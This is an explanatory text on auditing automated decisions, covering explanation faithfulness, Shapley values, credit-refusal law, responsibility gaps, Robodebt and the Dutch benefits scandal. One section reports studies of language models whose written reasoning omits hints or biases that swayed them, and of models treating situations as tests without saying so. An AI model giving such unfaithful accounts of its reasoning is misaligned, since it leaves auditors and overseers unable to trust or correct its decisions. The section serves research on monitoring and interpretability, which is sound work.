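But the comparison would have taken little work. An auditor who looks for occasional mistakes may need thousands of cases, whereas a fault in a formula affects every case the formula applies to. Someone with the published research and a spreadsheet could have found the swap by recalculating the risk for one long-term prisoner. Finding the wrong number for drug misuse would have taken slightly longer, because it affects only some clients. If 30 per cent of clients misuse drugs, the chance that ten random cases include at least one of them is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97 per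 cent. The tester would have to compare the percentages as well as the categories, because even the faulty software put most combinations in the correct category. Programmers can automate such a test with a few dozen worked examples and run it whenever they change the code.

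## Whether an explanation shows how the decision was reached

The inspectors could find the faults in OxRec because its formula was short enough to recalculate. Many models are too complex for anyone to learn much by following the arithmetic, so organisations offer an explanation of the output instead. "Explanation" can mean several things, and not all of them are evidence of how a decision was reached.

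A justification gives reasons why a decision would be right. For example, the city that refused Pereira benefits could write that the benefit rules exclude people who conceal income. A lawyer can check this statement against the rules, but the city could have written it even if it had picked her at random. A list of influential factors names the inputs that affected the output, such as the June figure from the payroll register. A description of the process sets out what the software and the staff did at each step, from the misread income field to the caseworker's refusal.

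A list or description is evidence of how a decision was reached only if it is faithful, meaning that it names the factors that produced the output. A faithful explanation can reveal a bad decision, as in "We stopped your payment because our software misread your holiday allowance." An unfaithful explanation may sound sensible, which makes it hard to spot. The risk of unfaithfulness is greatest with post-hoc explanations, which a separate method or the model itself produces after the output.

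### Exact reasons for a refused loan

Suppose Pereira applies to a bank for a loan. The bank awards points for four factors and approves anyone who reaches 90. She gets 72.

| Factor | Pereira | Average of all applicants | Average of applicants who barely passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 20 | 38 | 26 |
| Time in current job | 8 | 20 | 19 |
| Unused credit on cards | 14 | 20 | 18 |
| Payment history | 30 | 27 | 28 |
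| Total | 72 | 105 | 91 |

The score is a plain sum, so Pereira's column is the entire calculation, and nobody needs a separate method to explain the model. If the bank's rules give 12 points for her time in the job and the bank gave her 8, she can prove the mistake by hand.

The main reason is less obvious. Compared with all applicants, Pereira is furthest behind on income, by 18 points, followed by time in her job, by 12. Compared with applicants who barely passed, she is 11 points behind on time in her job and 6 on income. Both calculations are correct. The main reason always depends on the comparison group, and the bank chooses that group.

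### How Shapley values divide an output

In more complex models, factors do not have separate points. A short time in a job might matter little for someone with a high income but a great deal for someone with a low one. A common way to divide such a model's output among its inputs adapts a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint venture among the partners. Lundberg and Lee developed SHAP, a widely used version for model predictions, in 2017.

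The inputs take the place of the partners. What they share is the difference between the applicant's output and the output for a baseline, which is a person or group used for comparison. The method switches the inputs one by one from the baseline's values to the applicant's and notes how much the output changes each time. The result depends on the order of the switches, so the method averages over all orders:

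share of an input = average, over all orders, of (output after switching it − output before switching it)

Suppose a second bank's model estimates the chance of default from income and time in the current job. Pereira earns €1,450 a month and has been in her job for one year. The bank could compare her with a typical applicant, who earns €3,000 and has six years in the job, or with a barely approved applicant, who earns €1,700 and has five years.

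| Income | Time in job | Chance of default, typical baseline | Chance of default, barely approved baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline's | Baseline's | 4% | 10% |
| Pereira's | Baseline's | 12% | 13% |
| Baseline's | Pereira's | 6% | 16% |
| Pereira's | Pereira's | 20% | 20% |

With the typical applicant as the baseline, switching income first adds 8 percentage points (from 4 to 12), and switching it second adds 14 (from 6 to 20). Income's share is the average, 11. Time in the job adds 2 points if switched first and 8 if switched second, so its share is 5. The shares sum to 16, the difference between 4 and 20 per cent.

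When the baseline is the barely approved applicant, income adds 3 or 4 and gets a share of 3.5, while time in the job adds 6 or 7 and gets 6.5. The top reason changes from income to time in the job, although the applicant, the model and the estimate of 20 per cent stay the same.

The method has other weaknesses. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion combinations of switched and unswitched values, so software usually estimates the shares or uses shortcuts that work for certain types of model. Some combinations describe people who cannot exist, such as a 20-year-old with fifteen years in the same job, and the model's output for them means little. Sundararajan and Najmi showed in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2020) that versions of the method differ in how they handle the inputs not yet switched. One version fills in their values using data from people who resemble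 the applicant, and it can assign a share to an input the model ignores if that input is correlated with one the model uses. An auditor could then wrongly conclude that a model relies on neighbourhood.

Shapley values are therefore much more useful to an auditor who knows the baseline and the version than to one who receives only a ranked list. Auditors can supplement them with a direct test. If the second bank refuses anyone above 15 per cent, the table shows that Pereira would have got the loan with five years in the job (13 per cent) but not with an income of €1,700 (16 per cent). Companies can design models or explanations to mislead auditors, which is another reason to test an explanation against the model itself.

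### What US lenders must tell refused applicants

US law has required lenders to give reasons for credit refusals for decades. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give specific principal reasons and may not simply write that the applicant missed the qualifying score. The official interpretation of the regulation, which the CFPB quotes in its guidance, adds that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which makes faithfulness a legal requirement.

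Under the same interpretation, a lender may use either all applicants or those at or slightly above the pass mark as the baseline, so the first bank could lawfully put either income or time in the job at the top of Pereira's notice. According to the interpretation, giving more than four reasons is also unlikely to help an applicant. The choice of baseline hardly matters with only four factors, since income and time in the job would both be listed anyway, but in a model with 200 inputs it can determine which factors the applicant is told about. The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of employment" is a sufficient reason.

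These duties still apply after the changes to Regulation B that took effect in July 2026. The regulator ended disparate-impact liability, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and set new conditions for special-purpose credit programmes, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. None of these changes concerns refusal notices. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports a circular of 5 May 2026 in which the regulator reminded lenders that using an uninterpretable model does not excuse vague reasons. The description closely matches a circular from May 2022, so the date may be a mistake, but the duty comes from the regulation either way.

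To reduce the burden on lenders, the CFPB has removed the reasons for refusal from the data they must report on small-business loans. Auditors will therefore find it harder to compare reasons across lenders for these loans.

Colorado will go further than federal law in one respect. From 1 January 2027, a bank must show a customer all the data that AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and offer a way to correct inaccuracies, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). For someone in Pereira's position, this could be more useful than a ranked list of factors. She would see €2,900 next to "monthly income" and recognise the error at once, though she still would not know how much it had affected the decision.

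### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. (A credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily, as the court had held in its SCHUFA ruling.)

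The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. As in the US rule, the word "actually" excludes a plausible explanation made up afterwards. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

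Dun & Bradstreet had invoked trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that does so must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests case by case. A member state may not exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule. This arrangement suits an audit well because an independent body can check whether the short explanation given to the applicant matches the confidential material, which the applicant could not do alone.

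The court's suggestion about different data describes what computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation, such as "with five years in your job, we would have approved the loan". In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Pamuk argues that governments gain power over people by explaining decisions this way. A person can follow the advice or ignore it, but she learns too little to challenge it. Many different changes would usually reverse a decision, and whoever chooses which one to tell her about influences how she lives. Pamuk's example is a child protection system that tells parents to move house or seek treatment if they want to keep their child. Pamuk wants governments to justify the whole system to the public instead, by standards that citizens have settled politically.

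Pamuk is right that an explanation can faithfully describe one decision without examining the policy behind it. A list of the factors that decided Pereira's benefit claim would not include the manager's decision to stop 400 payments a month. But the city could also give the public an excellent justification for scoring claims without anyone discovering the misread income field. An auditor therefore needs the justification to judge the policy and the faithful explanation to judge the case.

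### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand directly, instead of explaining complex ones. She reasons that if a simpler explanation matched the model in every case, the organisation could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that is simpler than the model must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model for 90 per cent of applicants, it is wrong for the other 10 per cent, and an applicant cannot tell which group she is in.

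Rudin also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate. She and her colleagues found that a few short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest in Florida about as well as COMPAS. Her theoretical argument is that, for many data sets, a large number of quite different models predict almost equally well, and a set that large is likely to contain a simple one.

One reply is that "almost equally well" can still mean many more wrong decisions. A lender with a million applications a year would make 10,000 more if accuracy were one percentage point lower. The difference, if there is one, has to be measured for each use, and a company that sells a secret model has little interest in measuring it.

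The other main reply is that Rudin's argument may not apply to every kind of data. Rudin's best examples use tables in which each column means something, such as income or the number of previous arrests. In a chest scan the inputs are pixels, and no short rule about individual pixels detects a tumour. Rudin's group has built image models that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, which helps, but a neural network still measures the similarity.

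People may also use a simple model badly. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 participants, many of whom estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Participants who could see how a small model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, perhaps because they had too much information to deal with.

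For benefits, loans and the risk of reoffending, where the data are usually in tables, Rudin's argument is strong enough that anyone who wants to use a complex model should have to show that it predicts better than a good simple one, and by how much. But choosing a simple model doesn't ensure that it will be applied correctly. OxRec was a simple published formula, and the software applied it wrongly for seven years.

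### Whether language models mention what swayed them

Rudin's remedy is not available for large language models, which have billions of parameters. However, these models can write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. This text reads like a record of how the decision was made, and an auditor may be tempted to use it as one.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer C. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably swayed it, and the researchers checked whether the reasoning acknowledged this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's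 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so an auditor should not treat length as a sign that an explanation is complete. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used the two percentages as the starting point for a larger study.

Young tested 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. These measurements are rough, because three methods of classifying the same responses produced overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

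A keyword search also suggested that models acknowledged hints in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Final answers are shorter, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a bank that stores only the final answer would lose most of the acknowledgements.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, studied decisions on loans, hiring and university admissions rather than exam questions with planted hints. For the loan task, they gave seven language models up to 2,500 invented applications. Another model suggested factors that might matter and wrote two versions of each application, meant to differ in only one factor. The researchers reported a factor if it shifted decisions in one direction and the tested model cited it in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision flipped.

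Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair with identical finances, it cited the debt-to-income ratio when refusing one applicant, but approved the other on the ground that good creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Either explanation would have satisfied a reader who saw only one file. Three of the models favoured applicants with better English by 2.1 to 4.8 points, but usually didn't cite language as a reason. Five models slightly favoured women.

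These effects are small, and about a third of all the reported effects had a 95 per cent confidence interval that included zero. Some rewritten applications may also have differed in more than the intended factor. The figures come from 2025 models and don't describe current ones. The method remains useful, though, and needs only black-box access.

### When a model needs its reasoning

Some researchers have suggested that such results depend on how easy the question is. If a model can answer without writing anything down, its written reasoning may be a rationalisation added to a settled answer. On hard questions, they argue, the model needs the written steps, so whatever influences the answer should be visible in them. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues tested this in October 2026 in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, using difficult tasks that included diagnosing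 thyroid disease from 22 facts about a patient.

They ran each case many times, with and without a particular fact, and calculated the smallest share of correct diagnoses that the fact must have influenced:

minimum share = (success rate with the fact − success rate without it) ÷ success rate with the fact

If a model finds the right diagnosis in 50 of 100 runs with the patient's sex included and in 40 without it, the minimum share of correct runs that depended on it is (50 − 40) ÷ 50, or 20 per cent. The researchers then looked only at cases in which the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of finding the right diagnosis without written reasoning.

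For the small model Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of correct diagnoses in these cases, and an entry about possible treatment with the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24 per cent. In its written reasoning, the model almost never said it was using either fact. In a further test, the researchers let the model reason without the fact and inserted it at the point when the model had settled on an answer. Inserting it this late produced only about 7 per cent of the full effect for sex and 14 per cent for the thyroxine entry. The facts had therefore apparently influenced the diagnoses mostly by changing the written reasoning, even though it rarely cited them.

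Sex can be a legitimate consideration in a diagnosis, so the fault is that the explanation left it out. A doctor checking the reasoning would not know that a wrong entry for sex could have changed the result. Bürger and colleagues tested models of up to 31 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their method also cannot establish whether sex affected a particular patient's diagnosis, because it measures influence over many runs.

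### What stated reasons are still good for

A model's account of itself can be incomplete and still contain information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They used 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases from fields such as health and business. Other language models served as the observers. They first predicted the answer to the second case from the model's answer to the first, and then predicted it again with the explanation as well. The measure was the share of avoidable errors that the explanation removed:

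gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, for instance, the explanation has removed 9 of every 30 errors, a gain of 30 per cent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

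But in roughly 5 to 15 per cent of cases, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it broke that principle and steered into the men.

A stated reason is therefore useful to an auditor, who can change that factor and run the case again. One run is not enough, because *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's explanations, like its answers, can vary between runs. An auditor also needs more than one measure to check a vendor's claim that it has made a model's reasoning more faithful, since *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that gains on one test may not carry over to others.

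Written reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI team that included Pachocki studied how well models solve problems without writing out steps and how much they can control what they write. Better basic training tended to increase the first ability, and reinforcement learning could increase the second. The team calls both abilities imperfect indicators but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

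### Reading a model's internal activity

Anthropic has acted on the same concern. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that its interpretability researchers had moved away from their long-standing aim of fully explaining how neural networks work, towards methods that can help with safety soon. One reason was that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team wants to inspect a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text.

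Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe one such method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train one copy of a language model to turn a set of activations into a written description, and a second copy to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without writing that it was one.

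An auditor should treat these descriptions with some caution too. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truth, so a description may contain false details that don't make the reconstruction worse. Information can also be present in a model without affecting its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A city or bank that rents a model through the internet usually cannot use these tools because it has no access to the activations.

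### The objection that human minds are opaque too

Critics of these demands reply that people do not know why they decide as they do either. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people which of two faces they found more attractive and then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice the switch, and many gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

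Pereira's caseworker could be just as wrong about her own reasons. Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that demanding a full account of a model's workings is a double standard when society accepts ordinary reasons from officials and judges.

The psychology is sound, but public institutions do not simply trust what officials report about their own minds. They require written reasons, keep the evidence and let someone else reconsider the case. If the caseworker writes that she refused the claim because of one month's income, an appeals officer can check that reason against the benefit rules, regardless of what she was thinking. Treating models and people equally would mean checking a model's stated reasons in the same way rather than simply accepting them.

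Pamuk adds that people can argue with an official in person, and that automation removes this protection. A mistake in software can also affect more people. A caseworker who misunderstands the income rule may wrongly refuse a few dozen claims a year, and her colleagues may notice. The same mistake in the city's software affects everyone who receives a holiday allowance.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) argued that discrimination by an algorithm can be easier to detect than discrimination by a person, provided that the law requires access to the data and the model. An auditor can run Pereira's file through the city's software repeatedly, with and without the June payment, to see whether the payment changes the result. The same test wouldn't work on a caseworker, who would recognise the file the second time.

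## Who can be held responsible for a decision many hands made

Suppose the auditor removes the June payment from Pereira's file, runs the software again and gets a score well below 70. The auditor now knows what went wrong, but not who should be held responsible. The contractor, the city and the caseworker each have a reasonable defence. The contractor can blame the city for never explaining how it defines income, the city can blame the contractor for not asking, and the caseworker can blame the red flag on her screen.

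### Four kinds of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) that "responsible" has several meanings, which people easily mix up when they argue about blame. Four of them, slightly adapted from Hart, matter in an audit:

- **Causal responsibility** means that what someone did or failed to do contributed to the result. The engineer who misread the income field is causally responsible for Pereira's refusal.
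- **Role responsibility** comes with a position. If the city's head of benefits has to approve every new data source, the income field is her responsibility even if she never looked at it.
- **Moral responsibility** means that someone deserves blame or praise. An engineer who asked the city for a definition and got no reply deserves less blame than one who guessed.
- **Legal responsibility** means that a court or authority can order someone to pay, repair or accept a penalty. The city may have to repay Pereira even if nobody there deserves blame.

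An auditor can establish causal responsibility by rerunning the case, and role responsibility by reading contracts, job descriptions and minutes. For moral responsibility, the auditor can report who knew what and when, but the judgement belongs to the forum Bovens described, such as the city council. A court decides legal responsibility after hearing the other side. The auditor should therefore report that the engineer's question went unanswered, and let others decide whether anyone was negligent.

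### Control and knowledge

Philosophers since Aristotle have usually set two conditions for blame. The person must have had control, meaning they could have acted differently, and they must have known what they were doing or been in a position to find out. Being in a position to find out is enough because otherwise an organisation could escape blame by never asking questions.

If the engineer worked for the contractor, and the city accepted the software without testing it on claims from June, applying the two conditions would lead to a different conclusion about each party's responsibility.

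| Party | Controlled | Knew or should have known | Can answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll register (data supplier) | The field's label and description | That "monthly income" is ambiguous | The vague label |
| Contractor (vendor) | The connection to the register | That benefit rules define income in their own way | The misread field |
| City (deploying body) | The purchase and the acceptance test | That many claimants get a holiday allowance in June | Accepting the software without a June test |
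| Manager | The threshold of 70 and what happens above it | That a high score does not prove an error | Stopping payments before anyone had checked them |
| Caseworker | The refusal, in the ten minutes she had | The yearly income rule | Misapplying that rule |

The caseworker's responsibility depends on whether she was free to decide otherwise. Responsibility for the misread field is harder to assign because only city staff knew about holiday allowances and only the contractor controlled the software. Either party could have obtained what it lacked by asking one question.

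### The problem of many hands

It is hard to hold any one person responsible for a decision that many people contributed to. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on public officials. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Several failures contributed, and no single person was behind all of them. The software had programming errors, and the manufacturer had removed mechanical safeguards used in earlier machines, tested the software poorly and responded slowly to reports from hospitals.

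Nissenbaum described three further barriers to accountability: people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their programs but disclaim liability for them. All three appear in Pereira's case if the city calls the misread field a glitch and the contract excludes damages.

A person can bear substantial responsibility for a decision even when many others contributed to it, as a committee vote shows. Suppose five managers unanimously approve the software without a June test, when three votes would have been enough. Each can truthfully say that voting against would have changed nothing. If responsibility required a decisive vote, none of the five would be responsible, yet a three-to-two vote would have made all three supporters responsible. Nissenbaum held that several people can be fully accountable for the same harm. She recommended explicit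 standards of care for software, and strict liability, under which a producer pays for harm from a defective product without proof of fault.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Many hands make responsible people hard to find. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that with learning machines there may be nobody to find, even if everyone did their job well. His argument runs as follows:

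1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they can sufficiently predict and control its behaviour.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The manufacturer fixed the rules it follows, and the operator can read the manual.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules through experience, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict or control it.
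4. For some of what it does, therefore, nobody is responsible.

Matthias thought that society could not realistically give up such machines, so it would have to live with the gap or revise its idea of responsibility.

The third premise fits most scoring tools badly. The model in Pereira's city, for example, stays fixed until the contractor retrains it, and someone has to release each new version and can test it first. The premise fits language models better, because even a fixed one may respond to a file in a way that nobody foresaw.

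The first premise sets a stricter standard for responsibility than people normally use. A drug company cannot predict which patient will suffer a side effect, but it is still responsible for its tests and warnings. Suppose the contractor tests the software on 10,000 correct claims, the software wrongly flags 2 per cent of them, and the manager accepts that error rate. He cannot know that Pereira will be wrongly flagged, but he has decided to put about 200 in every 10,000 honest claimants at risk of a stopped payment. He can be held responsible for that decision and for how quickly they could get their money back.

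If the tests were careful and the error rate then turns out to be 10 per cent for a reason nobody could have foreseen, a gap does remain, because nobody deserves blame for the extra 8 per cent. But the city can still repay the claimants, and the head of benefits can still explain the failure and correct it. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) similarly separates a gap in blame from gaps in explaining oneself, answering to the public and preventing harm. Matthias's argument is strongest for blame, which is the kind of responsibility an auditor least needs to settle.

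### Whether better organisation closes the gap

On another view, most supposed gaps in responsibility come from poor organisation. Nobody at the city had the job of telling the contractor how the benefit rules define income. If the city had given someone that job, that person would have been responsible for the misread field, no matter how the model worked.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this thought into a design requirement in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Under their tracing condition, it must be possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. That person has to understand what the system can do, and also has to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. (A separate tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts.)

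Pereira's city would fail the tracing condition. The contractor's data scientist understands the score but doesn't know that payments stop at 70. The manager knows that payments stop but thinks the score is the chance of fraud. The city could fix this by training the manager or by requiring both to approve the threshold.

A city could also comply on paper by giving the title of "responsible officer" to someone who can't change anything. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish explained the danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish observed that in accidents with automated systems, the nearest human operator often absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its builders. After Air France flight 447 crashed in 2009, much of the public discussion focused more on the pilots' errors than on how badly automation had prepared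 them to take over. Elish worked from a few well-known accidents, so she could not establish how common the pattern is. But an auditor who starts from Pereira's letter will come to the caseworker first, because her name is on it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded that they repay far more childcare benefit than was reasonable, mostly between 2005 and 2019. From 2013, the tax authority used a self-learning model, but only to select applications for manual checks. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a risk indicator, and that this was discriminatory.

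In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the debts came from an all-or-nothing rule that officials applied, not from the model. The highest administrative court upheld this rule until October 2019. A parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove she had paid the last €300 of her own contribution might have to repay the full €10,000. A separate fraud team also selected whole groups of parents because it suspected their childcare agency. Both practices would have continued even if the model had been perfectly fair.

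The learning model did not create much of a responsibility gap either. Nobody could have predicted every score, but someone had chosen nationality as an input. The authority had also been told about the wider problem. In March 2017 its legal adviser Sandra Palmen wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly in one large group of cases and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

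In December 2020 a parliamentary committee blamed the government, parliament and the courts together, and the cabinet resigned the following month. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation because they saw no sign of crimes by individual officials, and the tax authority, as part of the state, was immune from prosecution. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality data, which moved money from one part of the state to another. The state promised each recognised victim at least €30,000. Palmen joined the government in December 2024 as state secretary in charge of compensation.

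### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no machine learning, compared the fortnightly income that welfare recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records divided by 26, the number of fortnights in a year. Suppose a student claimed benefits for 13 fortnights without any income, then found a job and earned A$1,000 in each of the other 13. Her annual income was A$13,000, so the software assumed she earned A$500 every fortnight and calculated a debt for the months in which she had truthfully reported no income. Australian law required the use of actual fortnightly income, unlike the rules for Pereira's benefits, which require averaging over a year.

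Between 2016 and 2019 the government recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). Many of them did not owe what it demanded.

A royal commission, an inquiry that can compel evidence, then traced the scheme to named offices. Commissioner Catherine Holmes obtained over 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses for the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, delivered in July 2023. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. In February 2015, a briefing to the social services minister, Scott Morrison, still indicated that the proposal needed new legislation. The version that went to Cabinet soon afterwards stated that it did not. Holmes could trace the change because both documents had survived.

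In a sealed chapter, Holmes referred Morrison and five senior officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). It first declined to investigate, and began only in April 2025 after an independent review of that decision. In its report of 11 March 2026, the NACC found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six:

- Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015.
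- Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme in 2017.

It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison, who said in a statement quoted by AAP that he had "relied upon, and followed" his department's advice. As in Pereira's case, the people with control were not the people with the most knowledge. The minister could have stopped the proposal, but officials below him knew more about its legal problems. The two findings of corrupt conduct concern people who kept others from learning what they needed to know, and neither is about the software.

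Nobody will face prosecution as a result. The NACC concluded that it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, partly because criminal courts cannot use key admissions made during its investigation. An investigator who can force people to answer may learn more about what happened but make punishment harder. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times, but it could not punish those who had left. Canberra Daily reported that all the investigations Holmes had recommended were over by March 2026. The government had taken A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account. She called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

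Robodebt is good evidence that dividing a decision among many people can obscure who is responsible, even without machine learning. It also supports the view that organisation matters more than technology, since Holmes identified the relevant people once she had the documents and the power to question witnesses. A single case cannot prove that the same approach would work for every AI system.

### Whether it is enough for the organisation to pay

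There are good reasons to make organisations liable for compensation. A claimant need not prove which employee made the mistake, and the organisation can afford to pay and has a reason to prevent further errors. A junior employee is also less likely to be blamed to protect everyone else. Since finding the individuals responsible is so slow and leads to so little punishment, it may seem better to hold only the organisation liable.

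In the Robodebt case, evidence about what senior officials knew helped to determine how much the Australian government owed. The first class action settled in 2021, and group members received about A$112 million. The judge who approved that settlement had seen little evidence that senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. After the royal commission uncovered what they knew, the claimants' lawyers appealed and the government agreed to pay more. The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. It consists of A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which makes the average compensation about A$3,800.

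Payment also does little to deter a public body. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost of Robodebt to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, all of it public money. An official who expects to change jobs before the government has to pay has little reason to worry about the cost. And a settlement does not show which step needs to be fixed.

Naming people also has drawbacks. Officials who fear for their careers may write less down, leaving a future commissioner like Holmes with no briefing to compare with the Cabinet submission. A finding against two officials also doesn't change the rules for the next system. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, welcomed the findings in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026) but called for stronger regulation of automated decisions in government.

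It seems best for the organisation to pay for the harm and for the holder of a named office to be required to explain and correct each step. Assigning that office before anything goes wrong accuses no one, and it costs much less than holding a royal commission afterwards.

### How banks assign responsibility in advance

US banks have worked this way for years. In April 2011 two regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance on model risk, the risk of harm from models that are wrong or that people misuse. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers usually call SR 11-7, divides the work among several roles:

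- The **model owner**, in the business unit that uses the model, has ultimate accountability for its use and performance. The owner must also report new or changed models promptly.
- **Control staff** organise independent validation, in which people separate from the developers test the model and its assumptions. They should have the authority to restrict its use.
- **Internal audit** examines whether this whole arrangement works and reports to the board. Auditors who have helped to validate models should not assess the arrangement.

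The bank also keeps an inventory of its models, with the names of those responsible for developing and validating each one.

The central idea is "effective challenge", meaning criticism by objective, informed people who can get the model changed. It requires incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on loan sales has little incentive to object, and a competent outside consultant lacks influence if nobody has to answer their reports. The guidance also warns that users seldom challenge results that benefit them. A lending department may complain about a model that rejects profitable customers but never notice one that wrongly rejects cleaners.

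On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps effective challenge, clear roles and the validation of models bought from vendors. But it is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

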